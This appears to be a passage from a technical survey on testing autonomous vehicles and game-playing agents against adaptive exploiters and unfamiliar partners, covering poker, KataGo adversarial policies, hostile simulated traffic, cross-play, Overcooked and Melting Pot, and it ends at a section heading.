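Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used a substitute called *local best response* that takes much less computation. It needs no training, but it does need access to the strategy of the program being tested. After each bet, it calculates how likely the program is to hold each possible hand, then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming nobody will raise again. Since this is a legal way to play poker, its winnings are a lower bound on what the best opponent could win.

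At the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs beat one another by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-place programs, along with two older ones from the University of Alberta, against an opponent designed to defeat them. Each program lost more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750.

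Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but lost more than Act1 did to local best response. These programs had played each other for huge numbers of hands, yet the results were almost no help in predicting how badly they would do against an opponent that knew them well.

### Beating a robot by lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned through *self-play*, practising against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The robots had practised for at least 680 million time steps. The exploiter trained for 20 million, less than 3% of that, and stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

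The exploiter never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers replaced the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical value. The runner then won 99% of games against the exploiter, so seeing the exploiter's body had been enough to make the runner fail. The change also made the runner do worse against the ordinary blocker.

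An opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone didn't defeat the runner. Any exploiter test should include opponents like these to show how much of the harm comes from the exploiter's training.

The attack did poorly in a sumo game between four-legged robots, perhaps because the opponent in that game controls fewer of the numbers that its victim observes.

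Training the runner further against the exploiter cut the exploiter's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new exploiter against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the old one had at first, this time by tripping the runner up.

### KataGo and three failed defences

Programs far more capable than these robots can also be beaten this way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to defeat KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, yet amateurs beat it easily. It wins mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then capturing the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to ring-shaped groups, though novices can learn to defend them.

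Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions that resembled the known attack.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained an exploiter against KataGo and then trained KataGo against that exploiter.
- They built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was to blame.

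In this table, *search* is the number of positions the defending program considers before each move. About 64 is enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | Wins by exploiters the defence had prepared for | Wins by a new exploiter | New exploiter's share of the defender's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Nine rounds, search of 512 | A few per cent | 81% | Under 5% |
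| Nine rounds, search of 65,536 | A few per cent | 42% | 26% |
| New network, search of 65,536 | None prepared for | 78% | Not stated |

The first row is the clearest example in this literature of how testing against a fixed opponent can mislead. A tester who checked the defended program only against the original exploiter would have recorded a perfect defence, but the same exploiter won 92% of games after some further training. Tseng and colleagues also found an exploiter that used a quite different trick. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at a search of 512.

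The defences did make the program harder to beat at deeper search. The exploiter that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at a search depth of 512 won only 4% at 4,096, where the original exploiter had won 97% against undefended KataGo. More training had stopped helping the newer exploiter after about 1,400 days on a single graphics processor (GPU). A chart of wins by training budget shows this improvement, but a verdict of "broken" or "not broken" would not.

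Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence, which gives developers a strong incentive to stop after they have fixed the last known weakness.

### What a failed attack proves

An exploiter that succeeds proves that a weakness exists. One that fails proves much less, since for any set $E$ of allowed opponents,

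$$R(p, e_B) \le \max_{e \in E} R(p, e)$$

The test measures how safe the system is with scripted agents, but a safety claim requires knowing how safe it is when the other agents adapt. Running more test encounters makes the measurement more precise but doesn't reduce the difference between the two.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a poker program that distinguishes every possible hand but considers only a few bet sizes. When they limited local best response to the same few options, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which looks like evidence of a strong program. When they allowed it 56 bet sizes and made it wait until the last two rounds of betting, it won 2,403 thousandths per hand against the same program.

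Training can also fail if the exploiter never wins, because it then gets no signal about which moves to repeat. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against several stages of a chess program. The exploiters beat an early stage but not the later ones, probably for this reason. Yet the finished program couldn't beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5, so the exploiters' failure was little evidence of its strength.

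Luck also affects how well an exploiter does. In three of the nine Go rounds, the exploiter did rather badly against the newly defended program. Tseng and colleagues don't think those three versions were more robust, because the final exploiter beat all of them. The earlier exploiters had probably got stuck on a poor strategy.

An exploiter trained against the AV in the junction example would face the same difficulty as the chess exploiter. If it starts out driving like an ordinary driver, it has one collision in 100,000 encounters and learns almost nothing from the rest. Testers can reward near misses as well as collisions, or start training against a weakened version of the system. The Go exploiters, for instance, first learned to beat KataGo when it did almost no search.

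Testers should also run the exploiter on a system with a known weakness. When Timbers and colleagues did this with a poker program that always calls, whatever its cards, their exploiter won only 69% of what it could have. A company that reports a failed attack on its AV should be able to show that the same exploiter, with the same budget, finds a fault that engineers deliberately added to the AV.

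### Work since the Go experiments

Newer studies repeat the main findings in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports card-game programs that were closely matched when they played each other, but whose results against an exploiter differed by 28 points. The study used only one trained exploiter per defence, so some of that difference may be due to luck.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained an adversary to remove some of the victim's legal moves instead of playing the game. In small poker games, this adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Random testing may therefore become less reliable as systems become more complex, although these games have far fewer states than traffic.

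Other researchers have tried to reduce the training required. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a policy does badly, without any training. It finds these situations but doesn't produce an opponent that can bring them about. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained a poker agent to pick up an opponent's weaknesses from earlier hands in the same session, and the agent could exploit some opponents it hadn't trained against. This is closer to what a commuter does, since commuters don't get millions of practice runs against each new version of the software.

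### Hostile cars in simulated traffic

*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents Adversarial World Modeling, a method for driving. It adds a label to a learned traffic model to make a car either ordinary or hostile. At most two cars are hostile at a time.

The method first simulates ordinary traffic to find which cars could cause trouble. It then selects a main attacker and a possible partner, and a separate model decides whether to add the partner. It measures each attacker's contribution by rerunning the scene with that car driving normally and comparing the scores.

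The hostile cars have to move realistically, so the simulator checks each hostile movement before it takes effect. It looks for impossible jumps, movements off the map or into fixed objects, and implausible overlaps with the AV. If a movement fails a check, the car makes an ordinary one instead. About half of the proposed movements failed, compared with 6% in ordinary simulated traffic.

Nie and colleagues trained the hostile cars against Plan-R1, a learned planner, then tested them against seven planners in nuPlan's hard scenes. The mean score fell from 70.24 to 67.46 out of 100. Every planner's score dropped, including those of five planners that weren't used in either half of the training, so the attacks weren't specific to Plan-R1.

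But the drop is small, and little of it comes from collisions. Averaged over the seven planners, the score for making progress fell from 80.9 to 76.3, and the score for keeping a safe time to collision fell from 76.2 to 72.7. The collision score fell only from 87.7 to 87.4, and for two planners it rose. The hostile cars mostly got in the way and came too close. One likely reason is that they were trained to lower a mix of progress, comfort and safety scores. A tester who wants to know about injuries should reward the exploiter for collisions and serious near misses, and leave comfort out.

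### A hardened planner and the missing second attack

Nie and colleagues then stopped training the hostile cars and trained Plan-R1 to cope with them. After this training, the planner also drove better in tests with other traffic. Its score in nuPlan's hard scenes with replayed cars rose from 77.45 to 80.05, and its score on 80 specially built scenes with pedestrians stepping into the road rose from 34.89 to 40.70.

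Among hostile cars, the hardened planner scored 74.53, compared with 71.71 for the original. The hardened planner's collision score fell by 1.84 points when the cars turned hostile, more than any other planner's. The percentages are consistent with a set of 272 scenes, so the drop amounts to about five scenes and may well be due to chance.

The hardened planner never faced an adversary retrained against it. In the method's single round, the hostile cars learn to beat the original planner, then stop learning while the planner learns to beat them. The paper calls the adversary in the seven-planner test "held-out" but does not explain how its training differed, and it reports no new attack on the hardened planner. The hostile cars are therefore scripted agents. The choice of which cars attack can change as a scene unfolds, but it follows a rule fixed before the test began. The score of 74.53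 corresponds to the defended KataGo's result against its old exploiter, before anyone trained a new one.

Nie and colleagues give a mathematical argument for freezing the adversary. Suppose the hardened planner's choices differ from the original's by at most $\delta$ in total variation in any situation. If each of $H$ decisions is worth at most $u$ points either way, and later decisions count as much as earlier ones, the planner's total score against any fixed traffic changes by at most

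$$u\,H(H+1)\,\delta$$

Keeping the old adversary then understates the worst allowed attack by at most twice this amount, plus whatever the old adversary already missed. They acknowledge that nobody can directly observe how much it missed.

This bound is too loose to help much. With a decision every half second for eight seconds, $H$ is 16 and twice the amount is $544u\delta$. Two total scores cannot differ by more than $32u$, so the bound adds no information once $\delta$ exceeds about 6%. A planner that has learned to brake where it used to keep going has changed by far more than 6% in the situations that matter.

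The appendices also give different figures for how much a held-out adversary lowers the hardened planner's average reward. One table shows a drop of 0.004, and another, apparently for the same planner and scenes, shows a drop of 0.035. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the first half of the method with the hardened planner as the target. This would need no new technique, and the Go and humanoid results suggest that the new attack would regain much of the effectiveness that hardening removed.

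### Are worst-case opponents too unrealistic?

An AV maker could reasonably object that a system may fail such a test and still be safe among real people, who don't train for 1,400 GPU-days to defeat it. Exploiters also find behaviour that no sane person would try, such as lying in a contorted heap to confuse a robot.

Finding the Go attack took a great deal of computing, but Wang and colleagues report that human experts could then use it without a computer's help and consistently beat superhuman programs. Once someone discovers a trick that people can perform, others can copy it from a video. The contorted robot's trick is probably not one that people can perform.

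A stronger version of the objection is that people mostly want to save time, whereas an exploiter is rewarded for causing a crash. The choice of reward makes a large difference to what the test reveals. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that in a game two agents play together, an unrestricted adversary collected no coins, and every policy paired with it scored zero. The test therefore revealed nothing about the policies, and an exploiter that rams an autonomous vehicle similarly reveals little about how well the vehicle drives.

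The researchers then restricted the adversary to behaviour that would make sense with some possible partner. One policy scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with this adversary, which had learned to exploit the policy's reliance on both agents moving clockwise around each other. An unfamiliar partner with a different habit could expose the same weakness without meaning any harm.

For traffic, testers could use the exploiter's own interests as its reward:

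$$r = -(\text{seconds of delay}) - k \times [\text{collision}]$$

Here $k$ is the delay that the person would accept to avoid a collision. Training with a large $k$ produces an exploiter that pushes in only where the AV reliably yields, as the Austin driver does. A negative $k$ produces an attacker. Estimates of $k$ from the crosswalk experiments range from 3 seconds to nearly infinity, so testers should try several values. Testing against the exploiter comes closer to predicting what drivers will learn, while testing against the attacker is better for finding faults.

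### Choosing the limits

Once testers state the limits, they can report a worst-case result as an ordinary conditional claim, such as "With at most two hostile cars, none braking harder than 8 m/s², an exploiter trained for ten million encounters caused a collision in 5% of them." The difficulty is that testers have to choose the number of hostile cars, the braking limit and the amount of training.

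Plan-R1 scored lower as the number of hostile cars increased. It scored 75.86 in ordinary simulated traffic. Nie and colleagues report 74.40 with one hostile car, 71.71 when the method had the option of adding a second, and 69.60 when it had to add one whenever possible. The hostile cars also moved less like the recorded cars when a second was required.

Another of their comparisons, which uses short simulated runs, shows a tradeoff between effort and realism. The rewards are on a scale where ordinary traffic gives about 0.98.

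| Attack | Fall in planner's average reward | Average distance from recorded movement | Collision rate among other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, one attempt | 0.0064 | 1.55 m | 0.081 |
| Their method, worst of four attempts | 0.0242 | 1.47 m | 0.090 |
| Aggressive search, loosely constrained | 0.1249 | 5.06 m | 0.258 |

Taking the worst of four attempts nearly quadrupled the damage with hardly any loss of realism. Part of that increase comes from selection, since the worst of four runs in ordinary traffic would also look worse than a single run, and the comparison doesn't include four runs in ordinary traffic. The aggressive search did about twenty times as much damage as a single attempt, but its cars drove very unrealistically and often hit each other.

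Testers can set the opponent's physical limits from recordings, for instance by allowing the hardest braking and closest cut-ins that real drivers produce. They should then loosen the limits step by step and report each result, because drivers who learn about an AV may behave in ways the recordings don't include. Tight limits can also hide large weaknesses, as with the poker program that went from winning 536 to losing 2,403 when its opponent had more options.

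Some collisions are unavoidable even for an excellent driver. Testers can account for this by putting a model of a careful human in the AV's place, training an exploiter against it under the same limits, and comparing the two curves. They can also excuse collisions caused by cut-ins closer than the UN rule requires a car to handle, and report them separately.

Experience on the road gives a rough range for the training budget. A commuter who meets an AV twice each working day has about 500 encounters a year. A fleet of 1,000 cars with 200 encounters each per day has 73 million a year, and the public could in principle pool what it learns from them. But people need far fewer encounters to learn than reinforcement learning does. The participants who met a pushy simulated AV changed their behaviour within 36 encounters, so an exploiter's failure to find anything in 500 is no evidence that a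 commuter will find nothing in a year.

A test should also limit what the opponent knows about the system. The poker test had access to the program's full strategy, and the Go exploiters could query KataGo's network while planning their moves. One Go exploiter won 81% of games with this kind of planning and 13% without it. Other drivers see only what the car does, so an exploiter with inside access represents a well-equipped attacker better than an ordinary driver.

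Finally, a worst-case rate isn't an expected rate, because most people won't use the exploit. If a fraction $f$ of encounters involve someone who does, the overall rate is

$$f\,R(p, e_B) + (1-f)\,R(p, s)$$

The AV in the junction example has 10 collisions per million encounters and a limit of 20. If an exploiter causes a collision in 5% of encounters, the AV stays within its limit as long as fewer than about 1 encounter in 5,000 involves the exploit. The test can't predict whether the exploit will become that common, but the company can monitor how often it occurs after release and compare that with the threshold.

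## Testing with opponents and partners that keep learning

The exploiters in the previous section learned while the system they attacked stayed the same. After release, both sides can change: drivers learn about the AV, and the maker updates the software partly in response to what drivers do. To simulate this, testers have to run at least two learning programs at once, and most of reinforcement learning's guarantees then no longer hold. Even agents that share the system's goals often fail to work well with it if they learned with other partners.

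### Why other learners change the environment

Reinforcement learning assumes that actions have stable consequences. Suppose the AV takes action $b$ in situation $x$. The next situation $x'$ also depends on the other driver's action $a$, which the driver chooses with probability $q(a \mid x)$. The chance of reaching $x'$ is then

$$P(x' \mid x, b) = \sum_a q(a \mid x)\, F(x' \mid x, a, b)$$

where $F$ describes the physics of the road. If the driver never learns, $q$ is fixed, so $P$ is fixed and the AV faces an ordinary learning problem. If the driver learns, $q$ changes, and $P$ changes with it although the road and the cars are the same as before. Part of the AV's experience is now out of date. When the AV adjusts, it changes the driver's environment in turn, the driver adjusts again, and this may never stop. Researchers call this condition *non-stationarity*.

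With a fixed $P$ and a finite number of situations and actions, simple methods such as Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, are certain to approach the best policy. They only have to keep trying every action and shrink their adjustments at a suitable rate. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) points out that many algorithms lose such guarantees when several agents learn independently. A fixed environment whose state the agent can fully observe also always has a best policy that uses no randomness. But a predictable policy can be a liability against an opponent that learns, because the opponent can learn to exploit it, for example by playing paper against someone who always plays rock.

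More data doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the share of drivers who push in rises steadily from 1% to 20% over a year. An AV that averages the whole year's data will estimate the share at 10.5%, about half the true figure at the end of the year. Collecting data from a fleet ten times as large would reduce the random error in that estimate, but the estimate would still be about 10.5%.

### An attacker and a defender that learn together

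*Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (Hammar and Stadler, 2020) compared learning against a fixed opponent with learning against another learner. In its simulation, an attacker tries to reach one component of a very small computer network. In each round, the attacker either scans a component for weaknesses or adds a point to one of four types of attack on it. The defender adds a point either to a component's defence against one type of attack or to its ability to detect attacks. The attacker compromises a component when an attack's value exceeds the matching defence. If the attack fails, the defender may detect it and win.

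First, each side learned against a fixed rule. The fixed defender always strengthened the weakest defence in the network, and the fixed attacker always built on its strongest attack. Training ran for 10,000 iterations, with five random starts, in three versions of the network. The learning attacker's policy settled after about 500 iterations. It was deterministic, and the attacker scanned the neighbouring components and then attacked the weakness. The learning defender's policy was mostly deterministic too, and the defender used the attacker's predictability to defend wherever the next attack was likely to come.

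Both sides then learned at the same time. In the two versions with strong initial defences, the attacker's win rate steadied after about 1,000 iterations, and both sides ended up choosing at random among several actions. In the version with weak defences, the win rate swung back and forth more and more widely, even though the agents also practised against stored older versions of their opponents, a standard remedy for such swings.

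Hammar and Stadler conclude that deterministic policies work against static opponents but not against adaptive ones. This is very plausible, but they inferred it from the kind of policy each experiment produced, and they don't report testing a deterministic policy against a new learner. Some of the randomness might also mean that the agents hadn't settled on a policy, since the best action kept changing. A direct test would freeze a policy from each experiment and train a new opponent to exploit it.

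Even a steady win rate doesn't show that either side is hard to exploit. Two players can keep switching between rock, paper and scissors to counter each other while each wins about half the games. In the version that oscillated, a single measurement could have given a good or a bad result depending on when training stopped.

### Partners from a separate training run

Lanctot and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents that had no reason to expect an enemy from outside. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random numbers at the start, and then let an agent from one run play with an agent from another. If $\bar D$ is the average score of agents that trained together and $\bar O$ the average for agents from separate runs, the proportional loss is

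$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

They call the effect *joint-policy correlation*: each policy has come to depend on the particular policy it trained with.

| Game | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Reaching destinations | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

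In laser tag, an agent gets a point for hitting the other twice with a light beam. The scores in the table add up both players' points, so the loss means that agents that had not trained together tagged each other less often, not that one of them won. The loss was greater on larger maps, where agents see less of what is going on. There was almost no loss where agents could do well without paying much attention to each other.

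When Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against mixtures of policies instead of a single partner, the loss fell to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15% on the largest. On those two maps, these agents scored slightly lower with familiar partners. For the middle map, the published losses of 62.5% for single-partner training and 8.2% for mixtures don't match the scores printed beside them, which give 61% and 13%.

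An AV maker could run into this even if only its own cars are involved. Two training runs of the same driving software might produce different habits about who goes first through a narrow gap. Each version would do well in tests against its own copies. If the maker then retrains the software and updates half the fleet, the old and new versions will share the road without having been tested together.

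Researchers now usually call this kind of test *cross-play*, and they have made it harder. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) changed the partner and the surroundings at the same time. Two agents had to walk to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves on many layouts did well when the goals moved, but when the partner was also new, they scored only about half as much as agents trained with a varied set of partners. Tests that changed only the partner or only the surroundings would have missed part of the problem.

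### Cooking with people

For a safety claim, the most important unfamiliar partners are people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen, to test agents with human partners. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both get the same reward, so neither gains by hindering the other.

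The researchers collected about 16 recordings of two people playing together in each of five kitchens and split them in half. They used one half to train a model of a human player for agents to practise with, and the other half to train a separate *proxy human* used only in the test. Agents that had learned by self-play excelled with copies of themselves but did far worse with the proxy human, struggling to match even an agent that only imitated people. Agents that had practised with the human model did much better with the proxy human.

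The self-play agent failed in mundane ways. In a kitchen with two pots, it used only the top one and stood waiting for soup from it while its partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it moved as if everyone would go round in a particular direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

Sixty people then played with the agents, each person with only one type. The agents trained with the human model did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two, though the significance test apparently treats several games by one person as independent, which overstates the evidence somewhat. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people worked out what the self-play agents were doing and adjusted, which the proxy human couldn't do. In one cramped kitchen, for example, players learned which route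 the agent kept taking and got out of its way.

Here the scripted test was probably too harsh, and adaptation made the system look better. The same could happen with an AV if other drivers learn that it merges slowly and leave it room. A tester who lets the counterparts learn should expect improvements as well as new dangers, and shouldn't assume that the scripted result will be the better one.

Agents have since become much better partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in one ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with an agent trained on several different playing habits than with an expert human, although the evidence is thin (p = 0.045). In the 2026 study, 73 people played one short game with each of six types of agent, in random order. They scored highest with the new type and rated it the most adaptable. It had trained with varied partners in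 varied kitchens, but never in the two used for the test.

That agent does adjust within a game, because its memory holds information about how skilled the partner is, and it acts differently with a beginner. But its policy was frozen, and each person played only one game of 200 time steps with each agent. (In the 2019 study, each person played in all five kitchens with a single type of agent, for 400 steps each time.) The experiment therefore measures how well people and agents work together when they first meet, not how they would do after a hundred games, when the person knows exactly what the agent will do.

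### Melting Pot

Overcooked has two players with one shared goal. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for groups whose members have partly conflicting interests. Its motivating example is a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Developers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like. The agents then stop learning and are tested in the same game with *background* players they have never met. The tested agents are a minority of the group in some tests and the majority in others.

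The first version had 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Some agents were trained to maximise the group's reward in games such as stag hunt, where cooperating helps an agent only if others cooperate too. They scored about as well in training as selfish agents, but in the test their scores fell closer to the level of random play. They had trained only with cooperators, so the first defectors they met exploited them.

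Another test mode fills every place with copies of one agent. Some agents did badly because they had specialised and relied on others for the rest of the work. A traffic equivalent would be four identical AVs at a four-way stop, each waiting for another to go first.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 games and 250 scenarios. In several groups of games, including a version of Overcooked, the trained agents scored hardly better than random with unfamiliar players. In one cooking scenario, an agent that pressed buttons at random beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners, while the trained agents interfered. Every test with unfamiliar partners should include a random agent, since a system that does worse than random is causing problems.

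The scores can also be misleading. Agapiou and colleagues put them on a scale that usually runs from a random agent to an exploiter trained directly on the test scenario. In 16 scenarios, the exploiter learned nothing useful and did no better than the random agent, so it couldn't serve as an upper limit. In another game, the random agent scored so badly that all the other agents looked good, though none of them had learned to cooperate.

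*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest in which 23 teams took part and the organisers tested the final entries on 51 held-out scenarios. Average scores were a poor guide to cooperation, because the leading entries tended to earn their points in scenarios that didn't require it, while some lower-ranked agents cooperated better. The winner reportedly used hand-written rules for particular games, so its score is weak evidence of how it would treat a new partner. Language-model agents have a similar problem. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) found that few of them coped well across very different social settings.

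All the background players in Melting Pot are frozen before the test, so they are scripted counterparts. Testing a system with them is a good way to check whether it depends on familiar players, but to find out what people will learn, testers need partners that keep learning during the test.

### Regret when the opponent remembers

Theorists measure how well a learner does by its *regret*, the difference between its total loss and the loss of the best single action it could have repeated throughout. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best repeated action or falls below it. How reassuring this is depends on whether the comparison accounts for how the other agents would have responded to the repeated action.

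Let $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the learner's cost in round $t$, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. Ordinary regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)$$

The second sum replaces only the current action and keeps the actual history. It takes the opponent's behaviour as given. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this is inadequate if the opponent adapts, and define *policy regret* instead:

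$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a,\dots,a)$$

The comparison is now with what would have happened if the learner had taken action $a$ from the start and the opponent had responded to that.

Take a driver who meets the same AV every day and remembers only the last encounter. If the AV gave way last time, the driver pushes in. If it held its priority, the driver waits. The AV's costs, in invented units, are:

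| | Driver pushes in | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| AV gives way | 2 | 1 |
| AV holds its priority | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the driver pushes in on the first day and the AV gives way 100 times, for a total loss of 200. Holding its priority against a driver who pushes in every time would have led to a loss of 1,000, so the AV's ordinary regret is zero and giving way looks like the right decision. But if the AV had held its priority from the start, it would have lost 10 once and nothing afterwards. Its policy regret is therefore 190, and it grows by 2 with every further encounter.

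A learner that tries both actions at random won't discover this. The penalty for holding priority is 10 after an encounter in which the AV gave way and 0 otherwise, which averages 5. The penalty for giving way averages 1.5, so the AV would learn to give way.

The remedy is to repeat each action for more encounters than the opponent remembers. If the AV picks one action at random for each block of ten encounters, the average loss per encounter is 0.5 for holding priority and 1.95 for giving way, because only the first encounter in each block still reflects the previous block's action. Arora and colleagues prove that this kind of conversion works for any learner whose ordinary regret grows slowly, provided the opponent's memory is bounded. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) notes that the resulting bound on regret is somewhat weaker.

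If the opponent's memory has no limit, no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, a driver might judge the AV forever by their first meeting. Whatever the AV does in that meeting may be wrong, and nothing it does later can change the driver's judgment.

The positive result has limited use on the road. If a commuter has about 500 encounters a year and remembers the last three months, that memory covers about 125 encounters. Each block must be several times longer, so the AV could try perhaps one policy a year. The public's memory, which includes videos and newspaper articles, has no obvious limit. Some trials would also be dangerous, because the AV would have to hold its priority against people who expect it to stop. Low policy regret means only that no single repeated action would have done much better on the measure the designer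 chose, so the rate of harm could still be high.

### Steering a system that learns

If people can learn a fixed system's weaknesses, a natural response is to keep updating it. This helps against an opponent that doesn't think ahead. But an opponent that understands how the system learns can choose its behaviour to influence the next update. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, used the idea to create difficult training opponents for a poker program. The program, with settings $\theta$, improves its expected reward $V$ by taking a small step after playing an opponent with settings $\phi$:

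$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta V(\theta, \phi)$$

An ordinary opponent would try to make $V(\theta, \phi)$ small. Wu and colleagues' opponent works out the program's next learning step and makes $V(\theta', \phi)$ small, so that the program still does badly after it has adapted.

Practising with these and a varied set of other opponents produced a learner that adapted very quickly. After three updates, it won an average of 1.34 per game against an opponent that always called, roughly broke even against near-equilibrium play (−0.03), and lost 1.15 per game to an opponent that could see all the cards. Wu and colleagues used shaping to make the learner more robust, so their results don't show how far somebody could steer a deployed system over a long period. The games were also far simpler than traffic.

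The idea applies easily to the junction, though. Suppose an AV gives way to everyone if at least 5% of the last 1,000 drivers at the junction pushed in, and normally 1% do. Couriers who make up 5% of the traffic start pushing in every time. The share rises to about 6%, and the AV starts to give way to everybody. Once ordinary drivers notice and push in as well, the couriers can go back to driving politely and the AV will still give way. An AV with a fixed policy of holding its priority wouldn't have this weakness.

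Updating the system after release also creates a problem for the safety claim, because the test covered neither the new policy nor the new population. The rate becomes $R(p_t, s_t)$, in which both the system and the population change. A developer who relies on updates therefore has to test the updating rule as well as the current version.

### Choosing the populations and partners

A useful test needs several populations of counterparts from separate training runs, because agents from one run tend to share habits. If a dangerous habit develops in 10% of runs, eight runs have a 57% chance of including it, and 29 runs have a 95% chance. If it develops in a quarter of runs, 11 runs are enough for a 95% chance. Testing every pair of agents gives more measurements but doesn't add independent runs.

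The runs also have to produce different behaviour. In the 2026 cooking study, one method for generating varied partners ranked second of four in overall diversity, but two of its eight partners behaved almost identically in one kitchen. Testers should measure how differently the partners behave in the situations that matter and replace near-duplicates.

Developers should never train on the held-out partners or tune the system to their results. Holding out whole populations is better than holding out a few members of each, for the same reason that separate runs are better than one. A reasonable set for an AV would include:

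- populations from other random starts and from at least one other training method;
- models of human drivers, fitted to people whose recordings the developer didn't use;
- beginners and half-trained agents, who make different mistakes from experts;
- the maker's own previous software and, if possible, other companies' AVs;
- people who want something unusual. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, while an agent trained only with efficient partners keeps spoiling it.

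Testers should run the AV with each of these as a minority of the traffic and again as a majority. They should record what happens to the counterparts as well as to the AV, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, since an AV can avoid problems by causing them for others. Once developers have seen the detailed results, the partners are no longer really held out, so the next test needs some new partners.

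### How long to let the partners learn

A test should include as many encounters as its claim covers. For a claim about a commuter's first year, that is about 500. If the maker changes the software every two months, the commuter has about 80 encounters with each version, so the test should also change versions about every 80 encounters.

As with exploiters, a test with 500 encounters of ordinary reinforcement learning would show almost nothing. One option is to prepare learners that adapt quickly, as Wu and colleagues did, and check that they change their behavior within about 36 encounters, as people did with the pushy simulated AV. Another is to have volunteers meet the AV repeatedly in a driving simulator, which is slower and more expensive but tests the AV against human learning.

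Testers can recover much of the two main advantages of scripts, repeatable runs and efficient estimates of rare events, by saving copies of a learning partner. They store the partner's policy after, say, 0, 36, 100 and 500 encounters, and freeze each copy. Each copy is then a scripted counterpart, so engineers can rerun the same encounter and use importance sampling again. The copies don't show how the partner would have learned from a different AV, so a change in the AV's software requires a new round of learning.

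### Average, worst partner or trend

Suppose an AV is tested with ten populations of drivers. Nine each cause 5 collisions per million encounters, and the tenth causes 100. The average is 14.5, below a limit of 20, but this assumes that all ten populations are equally common. Reporting only the worst result would be too pessimistic if hardly anybody drives like the tenth population. It is more useful to report both figures, along with how common such drivers would have to be for the AV to exceed its limit. Here, that is about 16% of encounters.

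The trend can change the verdict from either figure. If the rates after 0, 36, 100 and 500 encounters are 10, 12, 16 and 19 per million, every measurement passes, but the partners haven't finished learning and the next measurement may well fail. To tell 16 from 19 with 95% confidence, the tester needs roughly 15 million ordinary encounters with each copy, or fewer with importance sampling. If the rates go up and down, as the attacker's win rate did in the network study, the last value means little, so the tester should report the highest rate over a long stretch and repeat the whole process from several random starts.

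## Making the system harder to exploit

If learning agents push in front of an AV more and more often during a test, the maker can change how the AV drives. Researchers have tried penalising people who push in, making the AV less predictable, planning for what people will learn, and training the AV among simulated drivers that also learn. Waymo has made its cars more assertive. The evidence for most of these remedies comes from small experiments, and each remedy has a drawback.

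### Penalising drivers who push in

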